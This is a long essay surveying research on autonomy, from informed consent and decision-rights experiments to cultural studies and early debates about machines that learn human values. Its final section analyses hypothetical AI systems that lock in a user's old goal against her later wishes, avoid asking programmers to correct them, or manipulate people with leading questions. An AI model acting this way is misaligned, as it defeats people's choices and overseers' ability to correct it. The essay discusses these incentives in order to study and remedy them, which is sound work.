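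*The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a national commission, set out principles for research on human beings. It did not cover ordinary medical care, but it gave a fuller account of what consent involves. Its principle of respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as autonomous agents and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished. Under this principle, consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a researcher has to tell people enough, make sure they understand it, and avoid getting their agreement through threats or improper rewards.

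These requirements protect autonomy in each of its senses. The subject can choose whether to take part, her understanding enables her to make that choice, and the ban on undue influence protects her from manipulation. The commission asked more of researchers than the D.C. Circuit had asked of doctors. A doctor only had to make a reasonable effort to explain, even if the patient didn't fully understand, whereas a researcher had to check that the subject had understood. The commission also thought that volunteers might want to know more about risks than patients do, since they take those risks without needing the treatment.

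The judges started from a right to decide about one's own body, and the commissioners from principles that they described as generally accepted in their cultural tradition. Neither group began by measuring what people want, and in this respect informed consent is closer to Kant's approach than to Mill's argument from desire, although its defenders can also give utilitarian reasons for it.

### Wanting to know and wanting to decide

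Patients can want information without wanting to make decisions. Jack Ende and colleagues (1989) measured the two wishes with a questionnaire, the Autonomy Preference Index, which scores each from 0 to 100. Their patients averaged about 80 for wanting information but only 33 for wanting to make decisions, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated. Age, education, health and similar characteristics accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in patients' wish to decide. Most patients also wanted less say in decisions as the illness in question became more serious.

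Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan (1992) surveyed 436 people newly diagnosed with cancer and 482 members of the public. They found that 59 per cent of the patients wanted their doctors to choose the treatment, while 64 per cent of the public thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result gives an observer reason to doubt healthy people's predictions about what they would want when ill. Wendy Levinson and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,765 American adults and found that 96 per cent wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions, but 52 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor.

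Preferences also differ between groups. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis, whether the doctor should say that the patient would probably die, and who should decide about life support.

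| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Fifty-seven per cent of Korean Americans and 45 per cent of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support. Ethnicity remained the strongest predictor of the answers when the researchers took education, income and other factors into account. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely than other Mexican Americans to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83 per cent against 60), but no more likely to want the patient to decide.

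The figures call for some caution because Blackhall and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and they asked what a doctor should do for an imagined patient. Someone may think that families should usually decide and still want to decide for herself, or the reverse. Cultural differences in the wish to choose also appear outside medicine, but these answers concern a dying patient, which is an extreme case for any theory of autonomy.

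In more recent studies, many patients want an active part in decisions. These studies often use the Control Preferences Scale. *Decisional Conflict About Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy in Patients with Breast Cancer* describes its five options, which run from making the final decision oneself to leaving every treatment decision to the doctor. *A scoping review: Understanding brain tumor patients' decisional needs and preferences* covers three studies that used the scale, two of brain tumour patients and one that also included bowel cancer patients. In these studies, 32 to 58 per cent of patients wanted an active role, 28 to 46 per cent wanted to share the decision, and 14 to 29 per cent wanted the doctor to decide. The samples were small, with at most 133 patients. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, a study of kidney transplant patients,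 only 6 of 71 wanted a passive role.

These numbers are well below Degner and Sloan's 59 per cent. Patients may have become keener to decide since 1992, or the studies may differ because they involved different illnesses and people. Dental patients in *Patients' preferences regarding shared decision-making in prosthodontic treatment* mostly preferred a passive or shared role, and the article cites another dental study in which patients wanted more autonomy at their first visit than after a diagnosis.

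How much control a person wants can change from one decision to the next. *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making*, a recent narrative review, covers parents deciding for their newborns, which is not quite autonomy over one's own life. Parents tended to leave urgent technical decisions, such as whether to insert a breathing tube, to clinicians, but wanted more control over feeding and holding the baby. Technical complexity, time pressure and the parents' familiarity with the decision appeared to predict how much control they wanted better than demographics did.

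### Whether the doctors missed something plain

One explanation of the older practice is that patients plainly wanted the truth and doctors failed to notice. The evidence on whether patients want information fits this explanation fairly well. *Talking to patients about cancer*, an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, reports that the share of patients wanting to know their diagnosis has often exceeded 90 per cent. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 98 per cent of patients wanted to know even if their illness was terminal. Most of the doctors judged this correctly, but about 15 per cent believed that their patients would rather leave the news to their families or not know at all.

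Being close to a patient may not help much either. *Breaking bad news* (Tse, Chong and Fok, 2004) reports that many Chinese families object to telling a terminally ill relative the truth and that doctors often go along with them, although a population study in Hong Kong found that most people wanted the information.

Still, it is hard to call the preference obvious in 1961, when only about 60 per cent of the American public gave a clear yes. The new practice may have caused some of the later rise, since people who expect doctors to tell them the truth may come to want it more. A careful observer in 1961 should have concluded that opinion was divided and that a policy of silence would fail more people than it pleased, which would have been enough reason to start asking patients what they wanted.

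Some doctors may have understood their patients well and kept quiet anyway. Spence did not disclose the risk of paralysis, partly because knowing about it might deter patients from surgery. That reason assumes that patients would have used the information in making their decision. He failed through paternalism rather than poor observation, so a more observant doctor could have done the same.

The wish to make the final decision was never close to universal in these studies, and in Levinson's survey slightly more than half of the public would have left the decision to the doctor. A rule that followed that majority would have let doctors decide, whereas informed consent gives the final decision to the patient whatever most patients want. On this point the law protected a right and did not depend on evidence of a common preference.

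A defender of the learning view could reply that the doctors were poor learners. They seldom tried the alternative or asked patients directly, and their profession taught them what to expect. A better learner would have found that preferences vary and asked whenever it was unsure. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the learner knowing that it is unsure. Oken's doctors and Novack's appear to have been confident in opposite policies, and a confident observer sees no need to ask. The duty of disclosure applies to doctors whether or not they are confident, and some researchers want a similar duty for machines.

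### Handing the decision over

A rule of consent can accommodate the many patients who would rather not decide, because choosing who decides is itself a choice. The doctor offers the information and the decision. The patient may take both, hear the facts and ask the doctor to choose, or ask the doctor to speak to her daughter instead. Lawyers call giving up the right to decide in this way a waiver. Blackhall and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and take part in decisions or prefer their family to handle it, and that doctors respect either answer. They warn that forcing the decision on a patient whose deepest values oppose it may be another version of "doctor knows best."

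Their survey also shows how much asking can improve on guessing. Suppose each person's answer about life support had described what that person wanted for themselves. A doctor who assumed every patient wanted to decide would have been wrong for 52 per cent of this sample. A doctor who knew each person's ethnic group and went by its most common answer would still have been wrong for 43 per cent. Better evidence about each person would reduce the error further, but a doctor can learn the answer by asking directly, without any theory of what Korean Americans or Mexican Americans are like.

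Mistakes are also easier to correct when doctors have to offer patients the decision, because a patient who doesn't want it can decline. If her doctor decides for her without telling her, she may never learn there was a decision to make, so she can't object, and her lack of objection looks like contentment.

Doctors still have to guess at some of what a patient wants to know. The D.C. Circuit recognised that doctors would ideally disclose whatever the particular patient would find significant, but thought they could hardly know this. It settled for what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. A patient with unusual concerns may therefore not hear about the one risk that matters to her unless she mentions those concerns. Asking whether someone wants to hear bad news can also give the news away, which is a real drawback for people who would rather not know.

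A waiver can be doubtful too. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004), a survey of Tokyo voters, found that about 70 per cent of those who wanted full and immediate disclosure of a diagnosis would nevertheless go along with the doctor's discretion. A patient who says "do as you think best" may want to be spared the facts, may want them badly but be too polite to insist, or may be giving in to her family. *The Belmont Report* counted manipulation through a close relative's controlling influence as undue influence, and the same worry applies to a patient who lets her son decide her treatment while he stands beside the bed. A doctor can see her alone, explain in general terms what she would be giving up, and ask again before the next major decision, since her wishes may have changed.

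## Experiments on what people give up to decide for themselves

A patient who tells an interviewer that she wants to decide may never have to act on her answer. Economists tend to trust choices more than statements, and several have tried to measure what people will pay to keep a decision in their own hands. But people also have practical reasons for keeping one. An aunt may do her own accounts only because she expects to do them more to her liking than her nephew would. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, argue that observation and surveys can rarely separate this instrumental value from any value that people find in deciding itself. If they are right, a machine that only watched people could see them keep decisions without learning why. An experimenter can change the situation until the practical reasons disappear.

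### A price for the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz put volunteers in pairs for *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). One member of each pair, the principal, started with the right to choose between two projects, one better for her and the other better for her partner, the agent. Whoever held this right also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal could keep the right or pass it to the agent. Before she knew how much effort he would choose, she had to state the minimum she would require from him to pass it on.

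At that level of effort, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each choice gives her a gamble, and if she cares only about the payoffs, she must value the two gambles equally. In the second part of the experiment, principals saw the same gambles again with no decision attached and stated how much guaranteed money each was worth to them. Suppose a principal values the gamble she had when she kept control at 150 points, and the one she demanded for giving up control at 175. The 25-point difference is the value she placed on making the decision herself. Her dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because it affects both valuations.

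On average, the gambles that principals demanded were worth about 17 per cent more to them than the ones they gave up, and a large majority valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and got very similar results for individuals. They also tested teams, which on the whole valued the right about as much as individuals did.

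But a principal might keep control because she wants to choose, to stop her partner from interfering, to have power over his earnings, or to rely on her own effort. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate these motives in France and Japan, partly by replacing the partner with a computer program, so that there was no other person to resist or have power over. Participants in both countries still valued control, and the only significant motive was a wish to rely on themselves. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, used a different experiment and found instead that most participants valued the right to decide because they disliked other people interfering, not because they enjoyed having a choice or having power.

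These explanations partly conflict. If people mainly want to keep other people out of their decisions, replacing the other person with a program should remove much of the value of deciding for themselves. The two experiments divide up the motives differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither experiment supports the simplest interpretation of the 17 per cent, that people love choosing.

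### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, dealt with a different rival explanation, that people may refuse to delegate because they are overconfident in their own ability.

Each participant prepared to take a quiz of ten logic puzzles, while a partner prepared for a different quiz. Participants looked at every question from both quizzes for fifteen seconds, then estimated the chance that the person assigned it would answer correctly. The payment rule rewarded accurate estimates. Participants learned only afterwards that they would make ten bets. In each bet, a participant chose whether to win $20 if she later answered one of her own questions correctly or if her partner correctly answered one of his. The screen showed her earlier estimates but not the questions.

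Someone interested only in money would always bet on the answer more likely to be right. If a participant thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of being right and her partner has a 55 per cent chance, but still bets on herself, she gives up a five-percentage-point greater chance of winning $20, which is worth a dollar on average. Overconfidence can't explain this choice, because her 50 per cent estimate already includes it.

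A 2012 draft of *The Control Premium* reports on 108 participants at the University of Delaware. Those who had stated odds bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, while their own odds implied 56.3 per cent. Accurate odds would have implied 50 per cent, so overconfidence explains about two thirds of the excess and a preference for control explains the other third. The preference mattered most when the two chances were within ten points of each other. In those cases, participants bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, while their odds implied 53.8 per cent.

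The published version reports a wider gap, with participants placing 64.9 per cent of bets on themselves against an expected 56.4 per cent. In the draft, 64.9 per cent is the rate in a separate group of 22 people who saw the questions but never stated odds. If the published figure also comes from that group, the actual and expected rates come from different people, and some of the gap may be overconfidence. Both versions estimate that the average participant would give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

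People varied a lot around the average. In the draft, 69 of the 84 people whose bets could be analysed individually behaved as if they had a fixed price for relying on themselves. On the stricter of two ways of estimating it, that price was zero for 45 of them, while 18 would give up money to bet on themselves, about $3 on average, and 6 would give up money to bet on their partner. Of the 45, 26 faced at least one tie, where betting on themselves cost nothing, and 19 of those 26 bet on themselves in every tie.

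Participants chose their bets in either case, and some paid for a result that depended on their own performance. This preference is closer to the aunt's wish to do the sums herself than to a wish to decide who does them, so it isn't quite a preference for having the choice.

An observer who saw only the bets in this experiment, and assumed that people want money, would wrongly attribute all the extra bets people placed on themselves to overconfidence. The draft warns researchers about this mistake. A machine watching the aunt could make it too. It would conclude that she overrates her arithmetic, and might try to correct a belief she doesn't hold.

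### Paying to choose between equals

Freundt and colleagues removed the instrumental value of choosing altogether. They first found two options that a person liked equally, then asked how much she would pay to choose between them herself instead of having a stranger choose for her. If the options are equally good to her, the only thing she gains by paying is making the choice herself.

Each participant made ten choices between two gambles. In every choice, the first gamble offered a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. The second offered equal chances of 600 points and a larger sum X, which a computer adjusted as the participant chose. Someone who cares only about the average payoff is indifferent when X is 2,100, because both gambles then average 1,350 points. Someone who dislikes risk needs a larger X. Freundt and colleagues fitted the answers with the same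 exponential choice model that value learning uses. They could control the options, whereas someone observing the aunt's Sundays can't. Ten choices were therefore enough to estimate both a person's attitude to risk and how consistently she chose, assuming that her attitude to risk follows a standard formula.

The experiment had 1,422 online participants from around the world. About 54 per cent would pay to choose for themselves, 27 per cent would pay to have someone else choose, and 19 per cent would pay for neither. The average premium for choosing was 5.2 per cent of the decision's total value. It was 5.3 per cent among the half of participants who chose most consistently, so careless answers in the first step don't explain it. When a coin toss replaced the stranger, 47 per cent of people would still pay something, but the average premium fell by half, so part of it depends on who or what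 would choose instead.

These results support a preference for having the choice, since nothing else was at stake. But the preference was small on average, and a machine that assumed everyone shared it would get the direction wrong for more than a quarter of these people. Knowing their age or income would not help much, because the preference varied little with either.

### Choices people would rather not make

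*Tragic Choices* (Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar, 2009) examines a decision with much higher stakes than a gamble worth a few hundred points. It studied parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents usually made that decision, while in France the doctors usually did. Parents who had decided tended to feel worse than parents who had not, and experiments with volunteers who imagined being in that position found a similar pattern. Those who decided seemed to feel worse because they saw themselves as the cause of the death. Yet people who disliked making the decision were also reluctant to give it up.

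An observer trying to infer a preference from the parents' feelings and behaviour would find that the two conflict. How the parents felt afterwards is a reason to take such decisions away from them, but their unwillingness to hand the decision over is a reason to leave it with them. An earlier paper by Botti and Iyengar, *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing* (2004), found the same conflict with much less at stake. People preferred to choose for themselves even among foods they disliked, but those who chose were less satisfied with what they got than those who had no choice.

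A better-known argument against choice has weaker evidence behind it. In 2000, Iyengar and the psychologist Mark Lepper reported that about 3 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams bought one, compared with about 30 per cent of those who stopped at a display of six. Many people concluded that choice overwhelms us. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd tried to reproduce some of these results with jam and chocolates and couldn't find the effect. Their 2010 review of 50 experiments found that the average effect of having more options was close to zero. Having many options may put people off under some conditions, but this is weak evidence that people don't want to choose. It also has little to do with the nephew, who isn't proposing to reduce the number of options.

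### When mothers choose

Cultural differences pose a more serious challenge. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) compared Anglo American and Asian American children. In the first of their two studies, according to Zuckerman's notes on a talk by Iyengar, children in San Francisco's Japantown solved word puzzles. Some chose the type of puzzle and the colour of the marker pen. Others were told that the experimenter had chosen for them, and others that their mothers had.

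The Anglo American children did best when they chose for themselves. In the talk, Iyengar said they solved about two and a half times as many puzzles that way as when somebody else chose, and it made little difference whether that was their mother or a stranger. The Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, less well when they chose for themselves, and worst when the experimenter chose. The second study found a similar difference when classmates chose.

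The experiment measured the children's motivation, not their preference, since nobody asked them who they wanted to decide. It also involved only pens and puzzles, and children who accept their mother's choice in such things may not accept it in larger matters such as marriage. Still, the Anglo American children did best when they chose for themselves and their Asian American classmates did not, so an observer who generalized from the first group would be wrong about the second. The observer would also be wrong to infer that the Asian American children didn't care who chose, since they did worst when a stranger did. They seem to have cared a good deal about whether they trusted the person choosing.

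Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled 41 studies and found that, on average, giving people a choice increased their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in doing a task for its own sake. The effect was larger in children than in adults. It was also larger when the choice was irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a pen, which suggests that people value choice for more than the better options it lets them pick.

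Culture can also affect how much a choice tells an observer. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reported six studies in which preferences and choices were more tightly linked for North Americans than for middle-class Indians. Suppose that two women each value one option one unit more than another. The first chooses it 95 per cent of the time, as the exponential choice model predicts when β = 3. The second often gives weight to what others expect, so she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, as the model predicts when β = 1. If the machine assumes that β = 3 for everybody, it will infer that the second woman's preference is only a third as strong as the first's. It would then give her preference a third of the weight when the two conflicted, although both are equally strong.

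Hernandez and Iyengar, in *What Drives Whom?*, suggest that people tend to feel agency as members of a group in cultures that stress interdependence, and as individuals in cultures that stress independence. If so, a daughter may feel that she took part in a decision her family made. Whether she decided for herself then depends on whether that counts as deciding for oneself.

### Acting willingly and acting alone

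The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue in their self-determination theory that people in every culture need autonomy, competence and close relationships. By autonomy they mean acting willingly and endorsing what one does, which they distinguish from acting independently. A daughter who follows her parents' advice because she believes in it is acting autonomously, even though she depends on them. She would be more independent of them but less autonomous if she defied them only because her friends would otherwise laugh at her.

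Valery Chirkov, Ryan and two colleagues tested this claim in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003). They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. Researchers in this tradition usually sort the reasons into four kinds. People may act because others would reward or punish them (external), because they would feel guilty otherwise (introjected), because they think the practice worthwhile (identified), or because it fits with their other values (integrated). A common way to combine people's ratings is:

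autonomy score = 2 × integrated + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Two women might each move in with her ageing father and rate each kind of reason for doing so from 1 to 5. The first gives integrated reasons a 5, identified reasons a 4, introjected reasons a 2 and external reasons a 1, so she scores 10. The second gives them 1, 2, 4 and 4, so she scores −8. An observer who saw only what they did would find no difference between them.

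In all four countries, both men and women with more autonomous reasons for their practices reported greater well-being. In a later meta-analysis, Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda (2018) found that autonomy in this sense was correlated with well-being to a similar degree in the United States and East Asia. Both findings are correlations between self-reports, so they may simply reflect happier people being more willing to say that they believe in what they do.

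The distinction answers part of the cultural objection. An Asian American child who trusts her mother may take up her mother's choice as her own, and so work willingly at a puzzle she did not pick. Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam found some support for this in *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), a set of four studies of Chinese schoolchildren. Having a choice mattered less to children who felt close to the adult choosing for them, but children who felt they were acting willingly were more motivated even when they were close to the adult.

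If autonomy means endorsing what one does, the theory's supporters can claim this universality, but they can no longer argue that people everywhere want to make their own decisions. The nephew could take over the accounts entirely without reducing his aunt's autonomy in this sense, as long as she was sincerely glad of it. Freundt and colleagues found that people's willingness to pay to choose was unrelated to their scores on Deci and Ryan's index of autonomy. The two measures seem to capture different things, so evidence for one shouldn't count as evidence for the other.

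Someone who makes her own decisions may be acting autonomously, and someone who hands them to her family may be autonomously dependent. If a defender of the theory can describe every case in one of these ways after the fact, no behaviour could contradict it. But Chirkov and colleagues measured people's reasons separately from their well-being, so they could have found a country where the two were unrelated, which would have counted heavily against a universal need for autonomy. The claim that everybody needs autonomy is therefore testable, as far as self-reports allow. People can need something, such as vitamin C, without wanting it, so the claim that everybody wants autonomy is a separate one, and it is much harder to test in this form.

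Self-reports also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. A woman brought up to obey may sincerely rate her reasons for obeying as her own. The questionnaire can detect guilt and fear of punishment if she recognises them, but it can't easily detect that her upbringing taught her to want to obey.

### Handing decisions to machines

In most of these experiments, the alternative to deciding for oneself was letting another person decide. Someone may feel differently about handing their accounts to software, which can't gossip or feel superior. Participants in Ferreira and colleagues' study still valued control when the agent was a program, though the program was very simple compared with a present-day AI system.

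People also turn down programs that would serve them better. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants were reluctant to use an algorithm that predicted much better than they did, unless they could adjust its answer. A small adjustment was enough, and allowing larger ones made little further difference. The participants seem to have wanted some part in the result more than control over it. If so, the nephew might satisfy his aunt by letting her check and sign accounts that a program had prepared.

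More recent research suggests that the kind of decision matters a great deal. Xin Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies of whether people prefer an AI system or a human being. People tended to prefer the AI system when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need attention to their individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tended to prefer the human. So the aunt might happily let a machine add up her columns but not advise her on whether to sell the house. But most of these comparisons were between a machine and another person, so they don't show how many people would rather decide for themselves.

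People may also delegate to avoid responsibility. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid volunteers according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent reported honestly when they did it themselves. When they could instead have a machine report for them, and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only about 12 to 16 per cent stayed honest. Delegating let them profit from a false report without making it themselves. Even so, about three quarters said they would rather do the task themselves in future. An observer who saw somebody delegate might infer that she trusted the machine or didn't care about the decision, when she only wanted to avoid responsibility for it.

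Outside the laboratory, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use its programming assistant, Claude Code. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, giving up many small decisions while keeping the power to step in. The figures come from the company's own records and don't show that the same people changed their minds, because people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product. It is also hard to say how strongly these users valued the control they kept, because nobody paid to keep a decision.

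### What an observer could infer

The economic experiments give fairly good evidence that many people value making a decision, or having its result depend on them, beyond what they gain from it. Most of the evidence comes from students and online participants who faced small stakes and a partner they didn't know. Within those limits, researchers have found the preference in several countries, including Japan, so it isn't only American. The preference is modest, and a sizeable minority has the opposite one. The evidence that people do better when they endorse what they do comes from more cultures, but it relies on self-reports and concerns a need more than a preference.

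These experiments mostly do not test the other senses of autonomy. None followed people long enough to see whether they minded losing the ability to decide, as the aunt might after a year without her account book. The experimenters also told participants plainly what was on offer, so the results are little evidence of how much people care about freedom from manipulation.

A well-informed observer would have had trouble discovering the preference for autonomy just by watching people. To detect it, researchers had to record people's beliefs before they bet, or construct pairs of options that each person liked equally, and everyday life rarely provides either. A machine that could ask questions and offer choices would be much better placed, though it would have to allow for people who say they want to make a decision and later regret having made it.

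Suppose it did all this well and measured the aunt's preference accurately. Going by the experiments, it might find that she valued deciding for herself at 5 or 15 per cent of what was at stake. If it added this to the other things she values, it would take the decision from her whenever it predicted that it would do better by a wider margin, which a capable machine might often predict. That is consistent with treating autonomy as one good to weigh against others, and many participants did accept such a trade. But the decisions they gave up were about gambles and quiz questions. The experimenters never asked how much money they would want for letting a stranger choose their spouse or their religion, and some people would refuse any amount.

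## Two early debates about machines that learn human values

Some of the earliest arguments about whether a machine would respect autonomy took place in online forum comments, among people who had no machine to test. One was about a programmer who leaves autonomy out of a machine's goals by mistake. Another, in 2015, was about whether a machine that learns its goals from people could also leave it out.

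### A value that the programmer forgot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that people value many things, and that a machine that pursued all but one of them could still produce a dull or pointless future. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a toy model of this idea in *On the fragility of values*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

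In Armstrong's model, everything people value consists of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and each has a score. The true value of a world, U, is the lowest of the hundred scores, so plenty of one component can't make up for a lack of another. A programmer tries to copy U into a machine but forgets autonomy, so the machine maximises V, the lowest of the other ninety-nine scores. Armstrong expected a terrible world to result, in which the machine wouldn't even allow people to lament, because it would have no reason to raise autonomy above zero, and if autonomy is zero, so is U.

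This result comes mostly from taking the minimum of the scores. Suppose there are only three components, friendship, health and autonomy, and the machine has 12 units of effort, each of which raises one score by 1. The best plan gives each component 4 units, so U is 4. A machine whose measure, V, omits autonomy gives friendship and health 6 units each, which raises V from 4 to 6 but lowers U from 4 to 0.

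If the true value were the sum of the scores instead, the same mistake would make no difference, because 6 + 6 + 0 and 4 + 4 + 4 both equal 12. A more realistic sum would allow for diminishing returns, for example by adding the square roots of the scores. The best total would then be 6, and the machine that leaves out one component would reach about 4.9. With a hundred components and 100 units of effort, leaving one out would lower the total from 100 to about 99.5. The same omission can therefore remove half a per cent of the value or all of it, depending on how the components combine.

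Armstrong's critics objected that using the minimum gives strange results. One commenter imagined thousands of policies that would each multiply almost every component a thousandfold but lower a single component by a thousandth of one per cent. If that component had the lowest score, the machine would have to reject them all. People don't treat small decisions this way, since participants in the payment experiments gave them up for little money. But adding up the components isn't obviously right either, because some people would refuse to give up the largest decisions at any price. Perhaps a sum works for small losses of autonomy, but Armstrong's minimum is closer to how people regard losing nearly all of it.

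Armstrong also argued that values are fairly robust once they are in the formula. Suppose the programmer remembers all hundred components but adds a stray term W, which is always between 0 and 1. The machine then picks the world with the highest U + W. That world's U can be at most one unit below the maximum, because W can't make up a bigger gap. In this model, a small irrelevant addition does little harm, even though leaving out a single component may ruin everything.

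### Whether the machine would produce autonomy anyway

Tim Tyler, a commenter on the post, denied that the terrible world followed. He pointed out that a thing can exist in large quantities without anyone trying to maximise it, as carbon dioxide does. He thought people probably value autonomy as a means of getting what they really want. If so, a machine that pursued their real goals would produce autonomy along the way, and leaving it out of the formula would make no difference. He also thought it a mistake to write such values in, because a machine that treated a means as an end would keep pursuing it after circumstances had changed and it was no longer useful.

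Armstrong answered that most things nobody maximises don't turn up as by-products. The modern world, for example, mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. Tyler replied that this was the wrong comparison, because most of the things people notice and seem to want are by-products of pursuing something else. Another commenter noted that the argument depends on the forgotten component not being a means to any of the others, in which case the machine will let it fall towards zero.

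The three-component example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose the friendship score can't be more than twice the autonomy score, because people who never decide anything for themselves make poor friends. A machine that pursues only friendship and health must then put some effort into autonomy. Its best plan gives friendship and health 4.8 each and autonomy 2.4, so U is 2.4, which is worse than 4 but much better than 0. Tyler's point is therefore sound as long as promoting autonomy is the easiest way to get something the machine pursues. If the machine finds a way to maintain friendships among people who decide nothing, it will stop putting effort into autonomy and U will fall back to 0.

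Tyler's claim about what people want was harder to settle. A commenter mentioned libertarians who would oppose a regulation even if it saved lives and made people happier. Tyler asked how anyone could know which of a person's values were inherent. A libertarian in the thread answered that people say which ones are. Tyler replied that people declare goals partly to look good, and that they take up and abandon libertarianism much as they do a religion. The libertarian then said he had just offered to help a seriously ill man end his life, if the man wanted that, and had risked prosecution out of respect for the man's self-determination. Tyler said that good deeds also bring good publicity, and the two soon gave up the argument.

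The argument from conversion seems weak. A man who loses his taste for music may still have once enjoyed it for its own sake. Tyler had better reason to distrust what people say about themselves, but if every sacrifice also counts as publicity, no behaviour could count as evidence against him. The later payment experiments are better evidence than anything in the thread, since online participants had little reason to show off. Tyler claimed only that autonomy was likely to be instrumental. If people want it even partly for its own sake, a machine that omits it will get that part of their values wrong.

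Another commenter proposed that the machine spend its first couple of years finding out what its programmers had meant. It could work out that they had forgotten autonomy, ask them to confirm this, and correct its goals. Others doubted that "what they really meant" is clear enough for a machine to find, and asked how anyone could tell a machine that understood from one that only reported that it did. A further comment attributed the problem to writing down all the values at once. Someone who tries to memorise a twelve-digit phone number before writing it down will probably make a mistake, but will probably get it right by writing each digit on hearing it, with the chance to ask for a repeat. People handle one another's imperfect grasp of their values in a similar way, by complaining and apologising.

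These last two suggestions are close to the learning view. Armstrong's programmer failed by specifying values by hand, and a machine that kept learning might have discovered the missing value. But it could do so only if its hypothesis space included autonomy. Otherwise it would do no better than the machine that maximises V.

### Locking in a job application

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, approached autonomy from the perspective of a machine that learns human values. Her *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* (2015) describes a machine that infers what people value and then acts on it without waiting for orders. She didn't recommend building one and thought her models were almost certainly wrong in detail, but she wanted something concrete to examine.

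Taylor's machine infers a person's goals, and the concepts in which she thinks about them, from what she does and what she can see. The goals it infers depend partly on its assumptions about how people plan. From the same record, it might infer that a woman wants a job or that she wants to finish a particular application form. Finishing the form is a subgoal, and people often change their subgoals, so the machine has to keep updating its estimate.

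This gives the machine a reason to stop updating. Suppose that on Monday a woman is applying for a job at a bank, and the machine values a finished application at 10. There is a 30 per cent chance that she will decide by Wednesday to train as a nurse, and a machine that followed her new goal would then drop the application. Judged by Monday's goal, staying responsive to her is worth only 7 on average. So the machine fixes Monday's goal in its own program, which is worth the full 10 because it will then finish the application even if she no longer wants the job.

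Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analysed a related fault with a deliberately silly example. A machine gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people, so it counts each cake or death as half a point. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths and score 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking the cake, which scores 0.5, or causing the deaths, which scores 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge its later actions by its current values. If it used the values it would have after hearing the answer, asking would score 2, the average of 1 for the cake and 3 for the deaths.

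That correction isn't enough when the machine can predict the answer. If it knows that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth 1 and keeping quiet is still worth 1.5. Armstrong pointed out that a clever machine might use leading questions, or question people when they were tired. The formal remedy is to require that no action the machine can take will shift, on average, how likely it thinks each set of values is to be correct, even given any particular fact. Without a condition like this, a machine that learns from people may have an incentive to manipulate them, and doing so would damage their autonomy through the process meant to teach it their values.

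Taylor suggested looking at what else the woman wants. She may want to finish the application, but she also wants to remain free to drop it. Taylor called this an instrumental preference for autonomy, and used it to explain why she would study moral philosophy even though it might change her moral opinions, which would be bad by her present ones. If the machine subtracts a penalty for the loss of this freedom, locking in the application is worth 10 minus the penalty. Staying responsive is better if the penalty is above 3. If the penalty is only 2, the machine would still lock the goal in, so it has to estimate the strength of the preference about right as well as detect it.

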